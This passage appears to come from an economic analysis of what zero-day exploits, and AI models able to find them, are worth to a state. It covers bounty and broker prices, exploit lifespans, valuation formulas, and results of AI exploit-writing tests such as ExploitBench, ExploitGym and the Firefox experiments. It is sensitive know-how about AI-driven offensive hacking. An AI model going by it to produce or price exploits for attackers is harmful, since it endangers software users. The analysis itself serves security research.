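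Apple also made its payments more predictable by building "Target Flags" into its operating systems. A researcher who captures a flag proves a particular level of control, such as the ability to run code, and that level determines the award. Apple then pays in an upcoming payment cycle, without waiting for a fix. This raises *p* in the formula above, but only for researchers who have a working exploit and not just a suspected bug.

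Google awarded over $17 million in 2025, more than 40% above the previous year, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Chrome accounted for $3.7 million of this and Android and Google's own devices for $2.9 million, as TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports. heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* gives the exact totals. Microsoft (2025) announced a record $17 million, and a year later exceeded it with more than $20 million, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. Dividing each total by the number of recipients gives a rough average:

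| Vendor and period | Total paid | Researchers paid | Average per researcher | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2020 to October 2025 | over $35 million | over 800 | about $44,000 | Apple |
| Google, 2024 | $11.8 million | 660 | $17,900 | heise online |
| Google, 2025 | $17.1 million | 747 | $22,900 | heise online |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $17 million | 344 | $49,400 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | over $20 million | 562 | $35,600 | ITPro |

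The average per report is lower than the average per researcher, since many researchers send several. Microsoft received 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026 and paid an average of roughly $8,000 for each. Its largest award was $200,000. It caps awards at $250,000 for flaws in software that runs on customers' own machines and at $100,000 for flaws in its cloud services. At a Google event in Las Vegas in 2025, researchers filed 77 reports and earned $380,000, about $4,900 per report.

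Even a complete chain can earn little. OpenAI paid $6,500 for one that the security firm Hacktron found with a rival's AI model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. Apple's $2 million is therefore not a typical bounty, just as a broker's maximum is not what brokers typically pay.

### The same iPhone chain at two prices

The iPhone allows a fairly direct comparison of vendor and broker payments, because Apple and the broker Crowdfense both publish a maximum for zero-click chains and for one-click chains. Crowdfense's one-click offer is for an attack through Safari.

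| iPhone chain | Apple, before November 2025 | Apple, since | Crowdfense, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-click | $1 million | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| One-click | $250,000 | $1 million | $2.5–3.5 million |

Crowdfense now offers 2.5 to 3.5 times as much as Apple for both zero-click and one-click chains. Before Apple raised its bounties, the same Crowdfense prices were 5 to 7 times Apple's bounty for a zero-click chain and 10 to 14 times for a one-click chain. Crowdfense had not changed its iPhone price since 2024, so the ratios fell because Apple raised its bounties. It would therefore be a mistake to estimate broker prices by multiplying bounties by a standard factor.

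The difference in what a seller actually receives may be smaller. One rule holds that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, though the evidence on actual sales does not confirm it. Under that rule, Crowdfense would pay $1.5 million to $4.9 million for the zero-click chain. At the low end of that range, a seller who could collect Apple's full $2 million would earn more by reporting the flaw to Apple. Apple could pay $4 million for a chain that also defeats Lockdown Mode.

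The bounty is a useful check on the estimate for this one target. A state that wants to buy an exploit chain good enough for Apple's top award would probably have to offer about $2 million, at least to a seller who could deal with Apple safely. The bounty is much less useful for valuing a firewall exploit or a component of unknown quality.

### How programmes responded to AI-found bugs

Google's changes to its Android and Chrome programmes in spring 2026 are especially informative because Google raised some prices and cut others. The new maximum is $1.5 million, for a zero-click chain that breaks into the Titan M2 security chip in a Pixel phone and persists, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Google pays up to $750,000 for the same chain without persistence. According to SecurityWeek, it still pays up to $250,000 for a full chain against Chrome, with a bonus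 of the same size for bypassing MiraclePtr, one of the browser's defences against memory errors.

Google said it would reduce some rewards and bonuses for other reports across both programmes, but expected its total payments for 2026 to rise, according to an announcement quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. If that forecast is right, Google will probably pay for more reports at a lower average price. Help Net Security adds that the revised programme favours kinds of flaw that automated tools struggle to detect.

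Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft has graded each report as Complete or Not Complete, and it may pay more for a Complete one (Microsoft, 2026). To qualify, the first submission must include a reliable and minimal demonstration of the flaw, the conditions an attacker would need, the likely consequences and, as far as possible, the underlying cause. Microsoft judges severity separately, so two researchers who report equally serious flaws can earn different amounts if only one submits a Complete report.

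Other programmes stopped paying altogether. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, announced in January 2026 that they were ending its bounty. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards reports on open-source software, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI-assisted research was uncovering more vulnerabilities. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source programme. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement reproduced in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

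Google complained as early as March about AI-generated reports of invented and trivial bugs, according to Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (2026). Google's October pause is narrower than some headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* explains that the company still accepts open-source reports about supply-chain flaws and may take some product reports through its cloud programme. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

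Some vendors kept paying but restricted access to their bug bounty programs. Apple, for example, limits open reports, though researchers can ask for a higher limit. GitHub, the code-hosting service, split its program into a public one and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Intel suspended a programme that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw and now accepts reports without paying for them. It gave no reason, but journalists suspect AI is the cause. AMD's programme is also suspended, though Tom's Hardware notes that the platform hosting it can suspend programmes automatically.

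### Which reports lost value

Checking a report costs the vendor money even when the report is wrong. Pesoli and colleagues base an example on Anthropic's search of Firefox, which led to 112 reports, including 22 that turned out to be vulnerabilities. They assume that an expert costing $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours per report. Checking all 112 would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or about $255 to $2,545 per real vulnerability.

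The Internet Bug Bounty's remaining awards range from $68 to $2,257, so checking could easily cost more than the reward. The hours and wages used to estimate the cost of checking are assumptions, and Anthropic's reports were probably much better than the average amateur's. A programme in which only one report in fifty is valid would spend about ten times as much on checking for each real flaw.

This explains why unproven reports lost the most value. Simple, isolated bugs also lost value, perhaps because vendors can increasingly find these themselves. A vendor has little reason to pay an outsider much for a bug it expects to find soon with its own model. Apple credited AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI with finding some of the nearly 90 flaws it fixed in one iPhone update in 2026. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March update and 966 in its September update, according to TechRadar.

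Prices held or rose for full exploit chains against well-defended products and for reports with convincing proof. Pesoli and colleagues expect this split to continue, with low prices for candidate reports and a premium for findings that are ready to fix, while private buyers keep paying separately for reliable access. This is a reason to value a model's easy finds well below its full chains, but the bounty record so far gives no reason to lower the value of the chains.

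Vendors set bounties by policy, so a bounty can change even when the supply of bugs has not. Apple doubled its top award six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and attributed the increase to stronger defences that made exploits harder to develop. Microsoft's average payment per researcher fell by 28% in the year to June 2026. Cheaper bugs could explain the fall, but so could Microsoft's decision to start rewarding flaws in third-party and open-source software. It paid about $800,000 for some 300 such reports, or roughly $2,700 each, and these smaller awards would have lowered the average even if AI had found no bugs.

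A vendor can also cut a reward and still receive the report, because many researchers want public credit or have no other buyer they would deal with. A broker who cuts its price, however, may lose the exploit to a rival. The bounty programme closures are even weaker evidence, because Google and curl were mostly responding to reports of flaws that did not exist. Such reports can force a programme to close without adding any usable exploits to the supply.

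## How long a zero-day stays secret and usable

A buyer pays for an exploit once, or in a few instalments, but can use it until the software's maker fixes the flaw. An exploit that works for seven years can therefore justify a much higher price than one that works for three months. Estimating *w*, the worth of one exploit to a state, from prices requires knowing how long exploits last.

The best public evidence is a RAND study from before AI models could find zero-days. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits that one private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and many of its products went to governments, so its collection may resemble a capable state's.

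### Which exploits were still secret

Three analysts read BUSBY's code and documents to find when its researchers had discovered each flaw. They then spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and blogs for any sign that someone else had made it public. Running the exploit against the latest version of the software would have been a more direct test, but in most cases they did not have permission to do so.

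Ablon and Bogart call an exploit alive while its flaw is publicly unknown and dead once the flaw is public. If an exploit uses several flaws, it is dead as soon as one of them is public. Many exploits did not fit neatly into either group, so the study used seven categories:

| Status | Exploits | Meaning | Used to estimate lifespan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | Flaw publicly unknown and present in current software | Yes |
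| Immortal | 13 | Flaw publicly unknown, in software the maker no longer updates | No |
| Security patch | 69 | Someone else found the flaw, and a patch or security notice followed | Yes |
| Publicly shared | 6 | Someone else described the flaw in public, without any security notice | Yes |
| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself | No |
| Code refactor | 21 | The maker removed the flaw while rewriting code, apparently without knowing about it | No |
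| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not establish the status | No |

The lifespan estimate also required a known discovery date, which left 127 exploits. Other people had exposed 63 of these by March 2016, when the data end. A quarter of the flaws became public within 1.51 years of discovery and half within 5.07 years, but a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years.

The study's best-known result is a mean lifespan of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart had to estimate this mean with a model, because about half of the exploits were still secret when the study ended. Their model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the yearly rate at which living exploits die. Under that assumption, the estimated mean lifespan is the total observation time for all exploits divided by the number of deaths. For example, if five exploits are observed for a combined 20 years and two die, the estimated mean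 is 10 years, even if none of the five has lasted that long. With 63 deaths, a mean of 6.9 years corresponds to about 435 exploit-years of observation.

The 95% confidence interval for the mean lifespan is 5.39 to 8.84 years. Most exploits fall outside that interval, since half last less than 1.51 years or more than 9.53 years. The study's summary mistakenly describes the interval as the likely lifespan of any given exploit. A state that buys one exploit is much less certain how long it will last than a state that buys a hundred is about their average lifespan.

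The mean could be too high or too low. The analysts may have missed some public disclosures and counted those exploits as still secret, which would make the mean too high. BUSBY also withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they were operationally sensitive. Many of those were probably still secret and in use, so including them would have raised the mean.

Ablon and Bogart looked for features that might predict how long an exploit lasts, such as the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public. None made a statistically significant difference. The estimated mean was 5.1 years for exploits that work remotely and 7.6 years for those that need existing access to the machine, but with so few deaths in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The study also has no separate category for iPhones or Android phones, the targets with the highest list prices,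 so applying the 6.9-year mean to a phone exploit is a guess.

The exploits BUSBY built from purchased flaws didn't last nearly as long as those it built from its own discoveries. It bought the flaws for nine exploits from outside researchers. Two of these flaws disappeared when the software's maker rewrote the code, and the other seven became public at an average age of 521 days, or about 1.4 years. Seven is a tiny sample, and Ablon and Bogart didn't have discovery dates for these flaws, so the true lifespans were somewhat longer. Still, most states that buy exploits are in the same position as BUSBY was with these nine. If purchased exploits generally last a year or two, the often-cited 6.9 years is far too long for valuing them.

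### Why 5.7% a year does not match a 6.9-year life

Ablon and Bogart also report that about 5.7% of a stockpile becomes public in a year. This seems to conflict with the 6.9-year mean. With a constant hazard rate, a mean of 6.9 years implies a rate of 1/6.9, or 0.145 a year, and the chance that a given exploit dies within a year is then

$$1 - e^{-0.145} \approx 13.5\%$$

This is more than twice 5.7%, mainly because the 5.7% is a median. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into one-year windows and calculated the share of the stockpile that died in each, removing the dead exploits before the next window began. The median share was 5.76%, but the shares varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. A median gives no extra weight to years in which an unusually large share died, while the estimate of the mean lifespan counts every death equally.

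The stockpile in this calculation also included exploits that the lifespan estimate left out, such as those whose flaws disappeared when the code was rewritten. These exploits increased the total but not the number of deaths.

The median is even stranger for shorter windows. For 90-day windows it is 0.87%, which adds up to only 3.5% a year. For one-day windows it is zero, because on most days nobody exposed anything. Over the full 14 years, about 40% of the exploits died, including the eight flaws that BUSBY itself disclosed.

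The right hazard rate for a valuation is therefore about 0.145. Using 0.0576 instead would mean assuming that exploits last 17 years on average. At a discount rate of 10%, this would overstate each exploit's value by about half.

### Rediscovery in public bug reports

BUSBY's records are private, so nobody else can check them. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead used the bug records of four software projects and published their data. Of the 2,679 serious flaws they collected, 12.7% had also been reported by a second, independent party. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL sample had only 57 flaws.

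Higher figures from the first version of the paper are still in circulation. That version came out in July 2017, and The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported its estimate of 15% to 20%. Herr and his co-authors then discovered that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They removed these and published lower rates that October. They also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, though that estimate is still on the publisher's page for the first version.

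Even the revised rates look higher than RAND's, especially over short periods. Within three months of the first report, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. RAND's mean lifespan implies that about 3.5% of exploits die within 90 days, and the faster death rate in the first year and a half implies about 4.6%. By comparison, rediscovery was about two to three times as common for Chrome and four to six times as common for Android. The gap grows to a factor of 11 for Chrome and 23 for Android if RAND's 90-day figure of 0.87% is used, but that figure is again a median.

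The two studies also began and ended their observations at different points. Herr and colleagues could observe rediscovery only between the first report of a flaw and its patch, since people have little reason to report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. Their one-year rates are hardly higher than their three-month rates. If second reports of Chrome flaws had kept arriving at the pace of the first three months, the share rediscovered within a year would have been about 33%, but it was 10.2%. Some of the slowdown may be because people find the easy flaws first, but patches must explain much of it. The published rates therefore cannot be used as yearly hazard rates for a flaw that nobody has reported.

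The flaws were different too. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws they could turn into working exploits for demanding customers. The bug records contain whatever people reported, including flaws that automatic tools find easily, and two people who run similar tools will often find the same flaw. Figures Herr and colleagues obtained from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, support this explanation. Rediscovery was least common for the most severe flaws, at 16.9%, compared with 28.1% for the next level of severity.

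Another difference is that a second discovery doesn't always end an exploit's life. The RAND study counted an exploit as dead only when its flaw became public. If a rival spy agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, the exploit still works, but its owner is no longer the only one who knows about the flaw. Neither study could count such secret discoveries, which may be common among governments.

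In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the NSA's hacking tools, which offer a tiny sample of a government's actual stock. Herr and colleagues write that, of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, one had already been used by someone else and patched by the product's maker. They are rightly sceptical of treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody knows how the leaked tools compare with the rest of the agency's collection.

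RAND's hazard rate seems the better starting point for exploits that a state would buy or build. The Chrome and Android rates suggest that RAND's rate may be much too low for flaws that many people could find with ordinary tools. An AI model's easier discoveries may well be flaws of this kind.

### Secrecy and use

RAND measured how long flaws stay secret. An exploit can stop being useful while its flaw is still secret or remain useful after the flaw becomes public.

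The 21 exploits in the code refactor category stopped working against current software even though no one had exposed their flaws. Several vulnerability researchers told Ablon and Bogart that code changes ended most of their exploits and that independent rediscovery was a less common cause. BUSBY's records show the opposite pattern, since other people exposed 75 of its exploits and code changes ended 21. If those 21 were observed for about as long on average as the others, counting them as deaths would reduce the mean lifespan from 6.9 to about 6.2 years. The reduction would be much larger if the researchers' impression is more typical of the industry than BUSBY's records are.

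Many secret exploits also go unused. One exploit development group estimated that half of its exploits never left its stockpile, while another said that 99% went to customers. Even an exploit that stays secret for seven years has no value to a state that never needs to get into the software it targets.

Using an exploit can also reveal it. None of the researchers Ablon and Bogart interviewed believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their flaws. But sellers generally don't learn when or how customers use an exploit, so they can't easily tell whether it was exposed that way.

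In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched security data from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before its public disclosure. They identified 18 such flaws. Attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months.

The 312-day figure is about an eighth of RAND's mean lifespan, but the two measure different things. Bilge and Dumitraș started counting when an attack first appeared in their data, by which time the attacker might have held the exploit for years. They could also include only flaws that somebody eventually disclosed, so exploits that stayed secret are missing. Their figure therefore probably understates how long a carefully used exploit lasts, though it may be a reasonable guide to one used widely enough for defenders to find.

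### What an exploit is worth over its life

Lifespan enters the valuation through a standard formula for a stream of income that may stop at any time. Let *u* be the value a state gets each year from using an exploit and *m* the yearly cost of keeping it working. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance that the exploit still works after *t* years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The state also prefers benefits now to benefits later, so it discounts a dollar received after *t* years to $e^{-rt}$, where *r* is the discount rate. Adding up the expected net value over all future years gives

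$$w = \int_0^\infty (u - m)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{u - m}{\lambda + r}$$

The hazard rate and the discount rate add together because both reduce the expected value of future use. The calculation must still subtract the cost of making the exploit, *c*, as in the formula for the whole model.

Suppose an exploit is worth $1.12 million a year to a state and costs $10,000 a month to maintain, the rate Williams agreed with his Russian buyer for support. The net value is $1 million a year. The $1.12 million is invented, but the comparison between lifespans in this table doesn't depend on it. The discount rate is 10%.

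| Mean life | Hazard rate λ | Worth of the exploit | Share of the 6.9-year worth | Basis for the lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.84 years | 0.113 | $4.69 million | 115% | Upper end of RAND's interval |
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | $4.08 million | 100% | RAND's mean |
| 5.39 years | 0.186 | $3.50 million | 86% | Lower end of RAND's interval |
| 521 days | 0.70 | $1.25 million | 31% | Exploits from flaws that BUSBY bought |
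| 1 year | 1.0 | $0.91 million | 22% | Hypothetical |
| 312 days | 1.17 | $0.79 million | 19% | Bilge and Dumitraș's attacks |
| 3 months | 4.0 | $0.24 million | 6% | Hypothetical |

The statistical uncertainty in RAND's mean lifespan changes an exploit's estimated value by about 15% either way. Using the wrong kind of lifespan changes it far more. An exploit that lasts as long as those built from BUSBY's purchases is worth less than a third as much as one with the 6.9-year mean, and cutting that mean to three months would reduce the value by 94%.

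Reversing the same formula gives the yearly value an exploit must produce to justify its price. A state that pays $1 million for an exploit with a mean life of 6.9 years breaks even if it gains $245,000 a year in net value. If the mean life is one year, the state needs $1.1 million a year, and if it is three months, the state needs value at a rate of $4.1 million a year. The staged payments in the Williams contracts suggest that buyers take seriously the risk of an exploit becoming unusable early.

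The lead time *T* of a stolen model limits how long the thief can produce exploits that it could not have made otherwise, but those exploits may keep working for years after the lead has disappeared. A state that steals a model with a six-month lead could therefore benefit long after those six months, provided nobody finds the same flaws with a newer model.

### Whether the hazard rate is constant

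The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an exploit that has survived nine years is as likely to die in the next year as a new one. With RAND's mean of 6.9 years, a quarter of exploits should be dead after 1.99 years, half after 4.78 and three quarters after 9.57. The actual figures in RAND's data were 1.51, 5.07 and 9.53 years.

The model fits the later years well but underestimates how many exploits die early. It predicts that about 20% will die within 1.51 years, but 25% did. The average hazard rate was about 0.19 in that first period, fell to about 0.11 until the fifth year, and then rose to about 0.16. Few exploits were observed for that long, so the late rise may mean little. A plausible reason for the high early rate is that other people find the easy flaws first.

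Using the three separate rates instead of the constant one lowers the exploit's worth only slightly, from $4.08 million to about $4.01 million, because the lower rate in the middle years nearly makes up for the early losses. For a large collection of exploits like BUSBY's, the simple formula is good enough.

A bigger worry is that the hazard rate may have changed over the years in which BUSBY was finding flaws. Ablon and Bogart suspect that it did, but they contradict themselves about the direction. They write in the summary that others found flaws from after 2008 faster, but in the main text that a number of exploits from 2008 onwards lasted longer. They warn that the chart behind both claims cannot support firm conclusions, since recent exploits had been observed for less time. If the rate did change over that period, a single average from 2002 to 2016 is a weak basis for valuing an exploit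 in 2026.

### Chains, heavy use and late patches

An exploit chain stops working when a patch closes any one of its flaws. If people discover the flaws independently, their hazard rates add. Four flaws with hazard rates of 0.145 each give the chain a rate of 0.58 and a mean life of 1.7 years. With the same net value of $1 million a year, the chain is worth $1.47 million, or 36% of the value of a single-flaw exploit.

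That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because some of RAND's exploits were already chains and their deaths are included in the 0.145. The study's evidence on chains themselves is weak. Exploits that combined several types of flaw, grouped with a few that fit no main type, had an estimated mean life of 3.9 years, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 9.4 years. A state can also repair a chain if it has a spare exploit for the broken link, in which case the chain survives and the repair counts as part of the upkeep *m*. This is one reason a model that can produce replacements quickly might be worth more than the exploits it has already made.

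Attacking more targets can increase an exploit's yearly use value to a state, but it also raises the hazard rate because discovery becomes more likely. Suppose that quiet use keeps the mean life at 6.9 years and heavy use reduces it to 312 days. Heavy use then has to produce more than five times as much net value per year to be worthwhile. A criminal group that can make all its money in a week may accept the shorter life, while an agency that wants to read one ministry's email for years probably would not.

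Finally, the formula treats an exploit as worthless once its flaw is public, which ignores the patch gap. If the holder can gain a further amount *R* from machines that still lack the patch, the worth becomes

$$w = \frac{u - m + \lambda R}{\lambda + r}$$

With *R* at $200,000, again an invented figure, this adds about $118,000 to the value of an exploit with a 6.9-year mean life, an increase of 3%. For an exploit with a three-month mean life, it adds $195,000, an increase of 80%. The patch gap accounts for a larger share of an exploit's value when the period of secrecy is shorter. A state whose targets patch promptly would gain little from the patch gap.

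### Writing the exploit before the flaw becomes public

Writing an exploit also uses up part of the flaw's life. Ablon and Bogart had the necessary dates for 159 exploits, and the median time from finding an exploitable flaw to finishing a reliable exploit was 22 days. BUSBY finished 71% of them within a month, but 10% took more than 90 days and the longest took 955 days. Exploits that took longer to write did not last noticeably longer.

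RAND's figure of 22 days is much shorter than the six to eighteen months that DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees gave for the whole job, partly because it leaves out the search for the flaw, which usually takes longer than writing the exploit. In some cases the analysts could not find the original discovery date, so they started counting when BUSBY had already written a rough demonstration. BUSBY's researchers were also specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits.

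With a mean life of 6.9 years, the chance that a flaw becomes public during those 22 days, before the developer has finished writing the exploit, is less than 1%. It would be about 21% if the mean life were three months.

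## How many usable exploits a model produces and at what cost

The valuation formula needs the number of usable exploits a stolen model would yield in a year, *N*, and the cost of producing each one, *c*. AI developers have published plenty about how many flaws their models find and how often the models exploit flaws in tests, but much less is public about how many of those exploits a spy agency could use.

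A model first produces a candidate report, which is a claim that a piece of code contains a flaw. If someone verifies the claim, the flaw becomes a confirmed vulnerability. The model may then write an exploit that works in a test setting, where the testers have often told the model where the flaw is or removed some of the target's defences. The last stage is a usable exploit.

### From candidate reports to confirmed vulnerabilities

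Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 37,966 | From Mythos Preview and other Claude models |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | Includes 3,225 that no outside firm checked |
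| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |
| Exploit in a test setting | Not counted | |
| Usable exploit | Not counted | |

The 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes the findings that look most severe. The rate also counts some flaws that are of little use to an attacker. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a confirmed finding may be a duplicate or one that the maintainer won't fix. Maintainers sometimes leave a flaw unfixed because attackers can't normally reach the code it is in. In November Anthropic also lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others.

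Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix their own software. According to a May update, the model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those, confirmed that 1,587 were real, and agreed that 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. If the same share held for the rest, the 6,202 would contain nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities.

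Outsiders cannot check most of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it. About five months into the programme, the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with Anthropic's public ledger and found 202 fixes among 26,153 claimed findings. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, which will later let people verify that it held a particular document on a particular date, but not whether anyone could exploit the flaw.

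### How 112 real bugs became 22 vulnerabilities

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search of nearly 6,000 files in the Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The search produced 112 reports to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

Pesoli and colleagues divide 22 security flaws by 112 reports and get an acceptance rate of 19.6%, while Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 reports were true positives. Both can be right, because all the reports described real faults in the program, but Mozilla recognised no security consequences for most of them. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) likewise reports more than 100 fixed bugs, of which 22 were security flaws, and VPN Central's *Anthropic says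 Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities* lists the other 90 as additional bugs.

After Anthropic had validated a few bugs by hand, a Mozilla researcher also encouraged it to send everything in bulk, without filtering out crashes that might not matter for security. The 19.6% is therefore a poor measure of how often the model was wrong, but it does show that a count of real bugs can be five times the count of vulnerabilities.

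Mozilla later ran its own search with Mythos Preview, and the Firefox 150 release included fixes for 271 of the bugs the model identified. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The total is 12 times the 22 vulnerabilities from the earlier search. Mozilla attributes the improvement both to better models and to better ways of using them. Between the two searches, it had built its own system to run many searches in parallel, test each suspected bug and discard duplicates.

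The 180 high-severity bugs can't be counted as 180 exploits. Mozilla generally rates a bug's severity from the way the program crashes, without writing an exploit, and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit it. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because the browser confines each website's code in a sandbox, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Many of the bugs that Mozilla made public allow code to escape the sandbox, but an attacker could use them only in combination with other bugs.

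Mozilla's logs also show that the model repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used in earlier years. Each attempt failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of the browser.

### What the 181 Firefox exploits were

The most quoted figure about Mythos Preview's exploits comes from an experiment on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Anthropic asked the model to write exploits for vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already patched. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits, plus 29 attempts that achieved partial control. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

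The 181 exploits ran against a test program that imitated part of Firefox, without the sandbox or the browser's other defences, according to a footnote in Anthropic's account. Against a real copy of Firefox, each would have been at most one step in a chain of exploits, and only on a computer without the patch. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) is therefore wrong to call them "181 usable attacks".

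*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes Anthropic's technical documentation for the model on the 181 successes: "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". The success rate was 72.4%, which implies 250 attempts, and it falls to 4.4% with those two bugs removed. The experiment therefore mostly shows that the model could exploit two flaws repeatedly, which a state would count as two exploits at most.

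The blog post concludes that Mythos Preview was barely better than an older model on the remaining bugs. That may be true of this experiment, but other tests with many more bugs show a large difference between the two generations.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Academic researchers released two harder tests in spring 2026, and Cheng and colleagues report how Mythos Preview did on both.

ExploitBench, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch, which shows where the flaw is. It then has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program scores the result on 16 abilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses within the engine's process. To avoid counting lucky successes, the program repeats the important steps with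 memory arranged differently each time.

Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. That total combines six attempts at each flaw, three of them with prompts that encouraged the model to use its full allowance. No other model reached that level under the same conditions, but one other model did so on two flaws when it used its developer's own tools.

These exploits had to get past V8's internal sandbox, so the test is more realistic than the Firefox experiment. But success is equivalent to controlling only one browser tab. To control the rest of the computer, an attacker would still need to escape the browser's outer sandbox and might also need another exploit against the operating system.

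For one of the flaws, publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues note that reliability is critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target.

ExploitGym, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is much broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to break in and retrieve a secret code. In the standard version, the testers switch off optional defences, including V8's sandbox. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the flaws (17%), while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Mythos Preview retrieved the code 226 times, counting cases where it broke in through a different flaw.

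Anthropic also tested the model on known flaws in Linux. It gave the model a list of 100 and asked it to pick the ones it might be able to exploit. The model picked 40 and exploited more than half of them.

| Test of Mythos Preview | What the model received | Defences | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine | Flaws found by Opus 4.6 | No browser sandbox | 181 of about 250 attempts, nearly all on two flaws |
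| ExploitBench | 41 flaws and their patches | Engine's sandbox on, no outer browser sandbox | 21 flaws (51%) |
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, each with a triggering input | Optional defences off | 157 flaws (17%) |
| Known Linux flaws | List of 100, from which it chose 40 | On, with an exception described below | More than 20 flaws |

All four tests begin with a flaw that someone has already found. Pesoli and colleagues argue that this removes much of the difficulty, because a model that can exploit a flaw it is shown may need many failed runs to find that flaw in a large program. The model may also have already read about an old flaw. Carlini and colleagues say that in a few cases the model referred to published explanations of how to exploit the Linux flaw it was working on.

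The tests could understate what a state would achieve, too. A state would not have to stop after two hours or 300 turns, and it could have its own specialists help when the model got stuck. (SCONE-bench, a further test, concerns programs that hold cryptocurrency, and tests against simulated networks mainly measure what a model can do once it has an entry point.)

### Exploits against current systems

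The best evidence on usable exploits comes from Anthropic's searches of current software, where nobody told the model which flaw to look for. The results varied greatly between targets.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google-run testing programme. Carlini and colleagues graded the crashes on a five-step scale, where the highest step means full control over what the program does next. The model caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps, a handful on the next two, and ten on the highest, or about one for every 700 entry points. Opus 4.6 caused none on the highest step. The ten targets were fully patched, but taking control of a program in a test falls short of breaking into a computer that runs it.

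The OpenBSD search is the best documented and, for a spy agency, probably one of the least useful. Anthropic ran the model on this operating system a thousand times and got several dozen findings. The most serious lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not get into it, so even this finding is not a usable exploit in the sense needed here.

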